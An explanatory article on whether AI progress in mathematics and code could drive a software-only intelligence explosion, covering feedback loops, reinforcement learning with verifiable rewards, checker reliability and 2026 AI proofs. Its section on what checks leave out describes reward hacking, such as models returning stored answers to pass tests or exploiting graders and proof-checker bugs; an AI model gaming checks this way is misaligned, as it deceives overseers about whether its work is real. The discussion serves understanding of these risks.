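# Software-only intelligence explosion: could AI progress confined to mathematics and code produce a singularity?

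## What is a software-only intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems carry out the research that improves AI, and compress years of progress into months or less. It is software-only if the gains come from better algorithms, data, code and training methods while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. This has not happened so far, but the leading AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and the AI systems they have for this are strongest in mathematics and programming.

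The argument that an intelligence explosion could happen goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often quote that line without the condition, which Gizmodo reprints. Good had already predicted such an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), and thought it could end in utopia or in extermination.

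Good's argument shows that improvement could repeat, but it gives no reason to think that each round will be quicker than the last. It also leaves out what a machine needs besides thought, such as chips to run on and experiments to learn from. Good assumed a machine that surpasses people at everything, but a machine only needs to be good at AI research to begin the process. The present debate is mostly about that weaker condition.

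The process is often called recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies use the phrase for any contribution AI makes to improving a model, and others only for AI that improves models without people. In the first sense, it has been happening for years, since engineers already use one generation of models to write code for the next. Recursive self-improvement could lead to an explosion or to a modest speed-up that fades.

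### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops, where Good saw one. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, fine-tuning after the main training run, artificially generated training data, and how a finished model uses computing power while answering. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that TSMC uses. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

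Hardware progress supplies more computing operations, through better chips or more of them, while software progress gets more out of each operation. Researchers measure both on one scale, called effective compute. If a new training method reaches the same ability with half the operations, effective compute has doubled without any new chips. Similarly, if a trained model needs half as much computation per task, the same data centre can run twice as many copies. If those copies do AI research, the research workforce has doubled on the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, the chips of one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

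Chip design has long had this kind of feedback, with better chips running better design software, but no explosion followed. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be different because of the share of the work that machines do. As AI replaces people on more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

The software loop could turn fastest for two reasons. One is delay. A new leading model takes about three months to train, and fine-tuning takes much less, whereas a better chip design has to pass through a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. The other reason is that software research is probably the easiest of the three to automate. It is entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data themselves. Chip research depends on specialised knowledge that experts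 pass on to apprentices in other companies, and many of its experiments are physical. Forethought attaches rough numbers to each loop:

| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
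| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten, with energy captured on Earth |

So the quickest loop has the lowest odds. These estimates are judgements more than measurements, and they assume full automation and leave out regulation and conflict. The figure of twelve factors of ten is especially uncertain. About five of them come from making AI training as efficient as human learning, assuming that the first AI at the level of top humans will need a hundred thousand times as much computation to learn as a person does. The other seven are a very uncertain estimate of how far software could surpass the brain.

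If the software loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion by itself, one could still come later and start more slowly. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops.

### The narrower thesis

Good's machine was better than people at everything, but the abilities of AI in 2026 are uneven. Mathematics is one area of rapid progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours in the autumn of 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at a World Economic Forum session in January 2026 that coding and mathematics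 are easier to automate partly because one can verify the output, while a prediction about a chemical compound may need a laboratory test.

The thesis is that AI will become superhuman in mathematics and code first, and that this will be enough to set off the software loop even while its other abilities remain uneven. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could be superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general, and they count this as a reason why society might have more time to respond. Patel draws a more alarming lesson. Mathematicians prove conjectures largely to gain understanding, so a machine that works through conjectures one after another gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter, so a machine that tests recipes the same way gives them most of what they want.

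The thesis is really a chain of four claims:

1. AI improves fastest at checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can grade quickly, cheaply and reliably.
2. Enough of AI research is checkable, or close to it, for AI to take the work over.
3. Once AI does the research, the automated workforce grows fast enough to outrun diminishing returns, as good ideas become harder to find, and the limited supply of chips for experiments.
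4. The gains spread from mathematics and code to other work, or else superhuman mathematics and software change the world without spreading.

An explosion within AI research requires the second and third claims to be true, and the first explains why it might come soon. How much it would matter to everyone else depends on the fourth. If someone gave each claim a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%, so they could find every claim plausible and still think the conclusion is probably false.

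### Proofs and passed tests

"Checkable" covers both formal verification and automatic testing. In formal verification, a computer checks each step of a proof to confirm that a theorem, or a property of a program, holds exactly as stated. Mathematicians often write such proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. An automatic test is weaker because it only runs a program on some examples and compares the results with the expected ones.

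A hundred tests of a program that sorts lists of numbers show only that it sorts those hundred lists, and a program that had stored the hundred answers would pass them all. A formal proof covers every possible list, but only for the property that somebody wrote down. If that property is just that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is correct even though the program doesn't sort. The property must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

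Most of the rewards that have made AI good at programming are of the weaker kind. Developers train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model makes many attempts and an automatic check determines which ones to strengthen. The podcast interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, gives two examples of these checks: a correct answer to a mathematics problem and a passed unit test, which is a small test of one piece of a program. Neither is a proof, since a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and bad code can pass its tests. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, notes that on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept.

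This limits how much one can infer from AI's record in mathematics, where a machine-checked proof settles a conjecture. An experiment in AI research ends in a benchmark score, which is much closer to a passed test than to a proof.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

People who discuss intelligence explosions also talk about "the singularity", and they mean at least three things by it.

In a mathematical model of growth, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity, passing every finite level before a fixed date. Suppose AI's capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into twenty-four months. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, studies such curves in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and he is not sure that anyone in the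 field expects a real infinity. Some limit would take effect first. The model could still describe growth before that limit well, much as an exponential curve describes a growing population until overcrowding sets in.

More often, "singularity" means a burst of very fast but finite progress, such as years of progress compressed into months. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, speaks of the point at which AI can improve itself faster than people can understand or control. Jack Clark of Anthropic uses the word even more loosely. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) thinks it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", because AI has begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own. His claim is about what AI can already do, and one could accept it without expecting progress to follow any particular curve.

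In its broadest sense, the singularity is a transformed world. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, its accelerating growth, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Growth alone does not cause the discontinuity. Accordingly, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss a technology explosion and an industrial explosion separately from progress in AI itself.

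It is clearer to call the asymptote a mathematical singularity and the burst an intelligence explosion, and to use transformative takeoff for a fast rise in AI capability that changes the economy, science or the balance of power. An intelligence explosion could happen without the other two. It might multiply the output of every chip a hundredfold and then stop, and if its benefits stayed inside mathematics and code, hospitals and building sites might look much as before. The world could also change without an intelligence explosion. The economist Noah Smith, introducing a sceptic's essay on his blog, expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027.

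### Who expects it, and where the doubters stop

Patel, among the most confident, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said at the World Economic Forum that he had always imagined AI advancing this way, with models good at coding and AI research speeding up the development of their successors. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, say preliminary evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is possible. The camps' estimates can be close. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports two guests' odds of an explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts them above 50%, and Ege Erdil puts them at around 20%.

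Few skeptics dispute that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results can be checked. Hassabis is unsure about automating research, since it remains to be seen whether the self-improvement loop can work without a human in it. Lambert (2026) takes a similar position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects superhuman engineers within a few years, which will make experiments far easier, but not models of a dramatically different nature. The writer Ramez Naam accepts that narrow superintelligence is already here, but calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt the loop's strength, because their economic model suggests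 that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

Reed grants that AI research could be automated but disputes that the gains would spread to other work. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that in a data centre cut off from the economy it could not practise curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company. Ord, who thinks an explosion is improbable but credible, has a related concern. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that even a superintelligence developed in a data centre would resemble a brilliant new graduate, the best applicant for any entry-level job but not yet ready to run Apple.

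## Why does AI improve fastest where a machine can check the answer?

The first claim in the chain, that AI improves fastest at checkable tasks, has some statistical support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted growth curves to four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: a general index of benchmarks, an index of mathematics problems, and the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so they cannot show whether progress also sped up in other areas.

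The fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though a program grades it too. Models get five tries at submitting working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that developers had not trained models for those conditions. If so, acceleration requires both a reliable check and developers who use such checks in training.

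### One round of training

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then repeats this cycle thousands of times:

1. The model writes several different attempts at the same problem.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
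3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that the word choices in above-average attempts become more likely, and those in below-average attempts less likely.

One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns the comparison into a number called the advantage. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts, its advantage is

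$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their average.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model more strongly towards each success than away from each failure.

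If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time will produce eight straight failures about 92% of the time, which wastes most of the computing power spent on it. If the model solves a problem half the time, the chance that all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed is under 1%.

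Problems should therefore be neither too easy nor too hard. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares training on problem sets of different difficulty, with the same number of attempts for each. Training on medium-difficulty problems gave the best average score across five mathematics benchmarks in all three model settings tested. But problems become easier for the model as it learns. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model for 20 passes through the same problems. By the end, 64% of the training went to problems that the model solved on at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%. To keep the model improving, a developer has to keep finding harder problems.

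### DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a base model without the usual first step of fine-tuning it on worked examples. They rewarded the model when its mathematics answer matched the known answer or its program passed a set of test cases. They also rewarded it for putting its response in the right format, but not for the content of its reasoning.

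During training, the success rate of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the model's most common answer over several attempts raised this to 86.7%, far above the average human contestant. Its responses grew longer, and it began to re-examine its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had explicitly taught it to. Because its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, DeepSeek added other kinds of training to produce R1.

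The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows why checking each answer has to take little human labor. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If people had spent five minutes grading each one, the job would have taken over 200 working years. Checks also have to be fast. Evaluating software engineering tasks takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was not much better at them than the company's previous model.

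Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from a stricter checker. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it builds a proof in Lean one step at a time, with Lean either carrying out each step or rejecting it. A neural network suggests steps and estimates how many more the proof needs. A search program uses both to decide which line of argument to extend, much as a chess program explores moves. Unlike GRPO, AlphaProof discards its failures and learns only from results that Lean has confirmed. The main stage of training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

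At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. However, AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem, and experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AI reached the gold-medal standard a year later and has since solved famous open problems.

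### Where the problems come from

AlphaProof's predecessor AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against copies of itself, so it always had an opponent at the right level. Mathematics has no starting position from which every problem follows, so AlphaProof needed problems written in Lean, and people had written far too few.

Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. This took around 100,000 chip-days, more than the main training. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was correct 60% of the time. The rate was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

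A mistranslation does little harm in training, because it is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The training software gives priority to new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only sometimes. It gives low priority to problems that AlphaProof always or never solves, for much the same reason that GRPO learns nothing from eight identical results.

When a problem is too hard for AlphaProof, a language model can write hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations and intermediate results, and AlphaProof trains on these along with the original. Without this training, AlphaProof solved 33% of past Olympiad problems other than geometry with two minutes of search on one chip, and 44% with twelve hours. With the training, which took an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 58%.

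Language models can also set problems for themselves without Lean. One copy invents problems and another tries to solve them, and the first gets the highest reward when the second succeeds about half the time. But a newly invented problem has no answer key. Some researchers treat the model's most common answer as the right one, which fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Lean needs no answer key because it can check a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before. A model with such a checker can therefore keep learning beyond what humans know, without needing someone to find the answers first.

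### How reliable are the checkers?

The table ranks six kinds of check by reliability, meaning how consistently good work passes and bad work fails. The costs are rough estimates. The kernel is the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects a proof.

| Checker | Cost and time | How it can be fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Lean kernel | Usually seconds or minutes of computing, but an expert or a model must first write the statement in Lean | A bug in Lean, or a statement that does not say what its author meant |
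| Matching a known answer | Almost free and instant, if somebody already knows the answer | A lucky guess, or faulty reasoning that ends in the right place |
| Unit tests | Seconds to hours of computing, plus the work of writing the tests | Code that works only on the tested cases |
| A model grading by rubric (a list of criteria) | Seconds, for a small fee | Confident or flattering writing, and any other weakness of the grader |
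| Human judgement | Minutes to hours of an expert's paid time | Persuasive mistakes, tiredness and differences of taste |
| Real-world outcomes | Days to years, often at great expense | Luck, and causes that have nothing to do with the work |

Even the Lean kernel has had bugs that let it accept false proofs. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one that let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any false theorem accepted, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid and exploited another kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed an hour after it was reported, as the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts. That bug also got past the tool they recommend for checking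 proofs from untrusted sources, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text, as *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes.

The people who found these bugs were mostly looking for ways to break Lean, but a model in training has a similar incentive, because a false proof that exploited such a bug would earn the same reward as a real one. One defence is to use several independently written checkers, since a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each. Kumar nevertheless demonstrated a proof that fooled both the kernel and an outside checker. AlphaProof's developers rechecked every finished proof with the standard version of Lean and confirmed that each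 relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

Matching answers works better than one might expect. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read a base model's solutions to difficult problems that it rarely got right. The model had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 school-level word problems and five of six AIME problems. Many individual answers could still have been right for the wrong reasons, because one sound solution was enough for a problem to count.

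Reliability drops more sharply when a model does the grading. DeepSeek did not use learned graders for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. It did use them for qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer training with them risked the same exploitation.

Ranking feedback by relevance rather than reliability would almost reverse the order. A patient's recovery is better evidence of whether a treatment is worth having than any test of the software that designed it. But one recovery proves little, and the next result may take months. Chan and colleagues contrast mathematics and coding, where models learn from fast and checkable feedback, with biology, where progress may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

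### New ability or sharper use of the old?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can only strengthen attempts that a model already makes. Some researchers conclude that it creates no new abilities and only makes the model more consistent at using those the base model already has. If they are right, RLVR will stop helping once the model fully uses those abilities, and a software loop would then need other methods or a new base model, which takes months to train.

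Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by RLVR beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

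Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 10% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, however often it tries.

The researchers found that distillation, which means training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did add new abilities. Distillation is less useful to the developer of the world's strongest model, who has no stronger model to copy.

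Chen and colleagues reply that pass@256 is a misleading measure of what RLVR teaches. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is effectively 1. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. In their experiment, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised the single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This suggests that much of the loss comes from training for too long on problems the model can already solve.

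They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although the model stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training requires a version of RLVR that penalises every wrong answer, because GRPO provides no training signal when all eight attempts fail. However, 256 failures by the base model do not prove that it lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so the base model may already have had some of these "new" abilities but rarely shown them.

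Studies of what happens inside models also disagree. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 stages of training and tested whether its internal activity distinguished sound reasoning from reasoning with planted mistakes. The activity distinguished the two about equally well at every stage, which they take as evidence of sharpening. But training had raised the model's first-try accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little change to find. Its score with 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues would have expected a fall. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features that are linked to reasoning and appeared only later in training.

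The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that better use of old skills can make previously unsolvable problems solvable, because errors multiply along a chain of reasoning. If a proof has 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete it about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. The model can now prove something that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

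So sharpening limits progress less than it first appears to, especially on long tasks such as research projects, though it still needs a base model that succeeds at the individual steps reasonably often. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that RLVR mostly sharpens what the base model can already do, but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Most of the controlled experiments used small models, and nobody has published an equally well-controlled comparison for the systems that solved open problems in 2026. Those systems do show that the full method, including larger base models and far more computation per problem, can produce results that no human had found.

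### What a check leaves out

An automatic check tests only what somebody specified, so a model can earn the reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. This is called reward hacking. Suppose a programming problem is too hard for a model, and six of its eight attempts fail. The other two cheat by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. Both pass the tests, so each gets an advantage of +1.73, and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time. If only one attempt had cheated, its advantage would have been +2.65. Because the formula gives rarer successes a larger advantage, training reinforces a successful cheat most strongly on problems the model can't solve honestly.

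The tests can also be faulty. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench, are flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that the benchmark had become a poor measure of the best models because of faults in its tests and because its tasks had leaked into training data (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

Code can also pass a sound test and still be unusable. Reed's figure for the benchmark, that maintainers would reject almost half of what the automatic grader accepts, comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They asked four maintainers of three software projects to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without telling them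 whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

After the correction, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the original problem. Maintainer approval also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence was weak. When METR looked only at the best models of each period, the difference shrank to about 4 points a year and was not statistically significant.

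This is good evidence that test scores overstate usefulness, but weaker evidence about what AI can do. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they had one attempt, without the chance to respond to comments that human programmers normally get. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The gap still matters for training, whatever its cause, because a reward based only on passing tests does not favor code that other people can maintain.

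Formal proof narrows this gap without closing it. If a translator mistakenly writes assumptions that contradict each other, such as that a number is both below 0 and above 1, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will rightly accept the proof. The translator that was right on 60% of Olympiad problems was accurate enough to produce training material for AlphaProof. But a mathematician would not be able to rely on it to know what AlphaProof had proved, which is why experts wrote the competition statements themselves.

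In software, a missing specification can leave a security hole. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes using an automatic tool that feeds programs malformed input to test a ZIP program whose developers had proved parts of it correct in Lean. The tool found two bugs. One was in a part of the program that nobody had written a specification for. It read the size of a compressed file from the archive and used it without checking that it made sense, so an attacker could crash the program. The other was in the supporting software that runs Lean programs, where a 156-byte ZIP file could make the computer write past the end of a block of memory. The proofs were valid, but they relied on that software being correct.

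## How uneven is AI's progress across domains?

If AI improves fastest where a machine can check the answer, mathematics should lead, because the proof checker Lean is stricter than the tests used to check programs. Mathematics did lead in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On October 6, it released hundreds of results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

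Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In August, Howlett explained in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis itself. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help, and a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks Metaculus users expected a proof somewhat earlier, because many do not keep their forecasts up to date.

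Famous successes can mislead, since people hear more about the problems AI solves than about those where it fails. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than most because, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, people had named it in advance, over three decades, as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI.

A fixed set of problems also avoids this kind of selection. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. With so few problems left to solve, Tier 4 can no longer measure much further progress.

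### Who did what in the proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Their positions determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how Lean's users certified the proof within a day. The theorem matched a statement that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy, where malicious code in the original files could not affect them. This guards against the kind of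 attack that Hulin had found in July. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check and later confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

By Alpöge's account, he set the direction and Claude went far ahead of him near the end. He had seen two different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards one where the same combination might prove the real hypothesis. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him. For example, the proof builds on an older argument that relies on an ingredient hard to find among ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate it by chaining together many copies of a construction called a theta lift. Claude proposed using √X copies for a sum of length X, which would be a thousand copies if X were a million. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the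 proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide.

People apparently did much less of the work on VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 and Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on November 23. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but Valiant conjectured that there is no comparably fast method for the permanent.

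The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. By Anthropic's proof, the permanent of a table with n rows requires at least

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

additions and multiplications, where c is some positive constant. A shortcut would need at most $n^k$ of them for some fixed k, which is the same as $e^{k \log n}$. However large k is, $c(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k \log n$, so no such shortcut exists. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, a Claude model found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean proof, and Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation.

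OpenAI has named no human authors on its results since May, so it is harder to judge how much its staff contributed. One of these results is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the company had an AI-generated proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI announced a result in theoretical physics at the same time. Lean had already checked the mathematics, but the physics result went to human experts for review.

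The division of labour between humans and AI is clearest for a new algorithm that connects all the points in a network using the links with the lowest total weight. According to the paper, GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and the three human authors then verified, simplified and clarified them.

These proofs are also evidence about whether training only sharpens skills that a model already has. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had long expected to require new concepts. Alexander Dunn, one of the experts who explained the proof for Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". That fits the sharpening view, and shows how much can be proved by recombining old ideas. But the same release's proof of the Unique Games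 Conjecture contains a construction unlike any that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz knew.

### Verified software

Formal verification of software now takes less expert labor too. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) contrasts this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took experts 20 person-years to verify.

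The seL4 team proved that its code meets a full specification, whereas many security properties are much narrower. For one library, Claude proved that certain test programs could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A library with such a proof could still calculate the wrong answer. Even so, proofs for 123 libraries would have been an enormous job for human experts.

### Where does AI lag?

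In late November, after OpenAI had also settled how fast computers can in principle multiply large matrices, Aaronson wrote that the week felt like the start of a singularity. He hoped it would "merely" be one for hard mathematics problems (Aaronson 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). Williams thinks AI models might indeed solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

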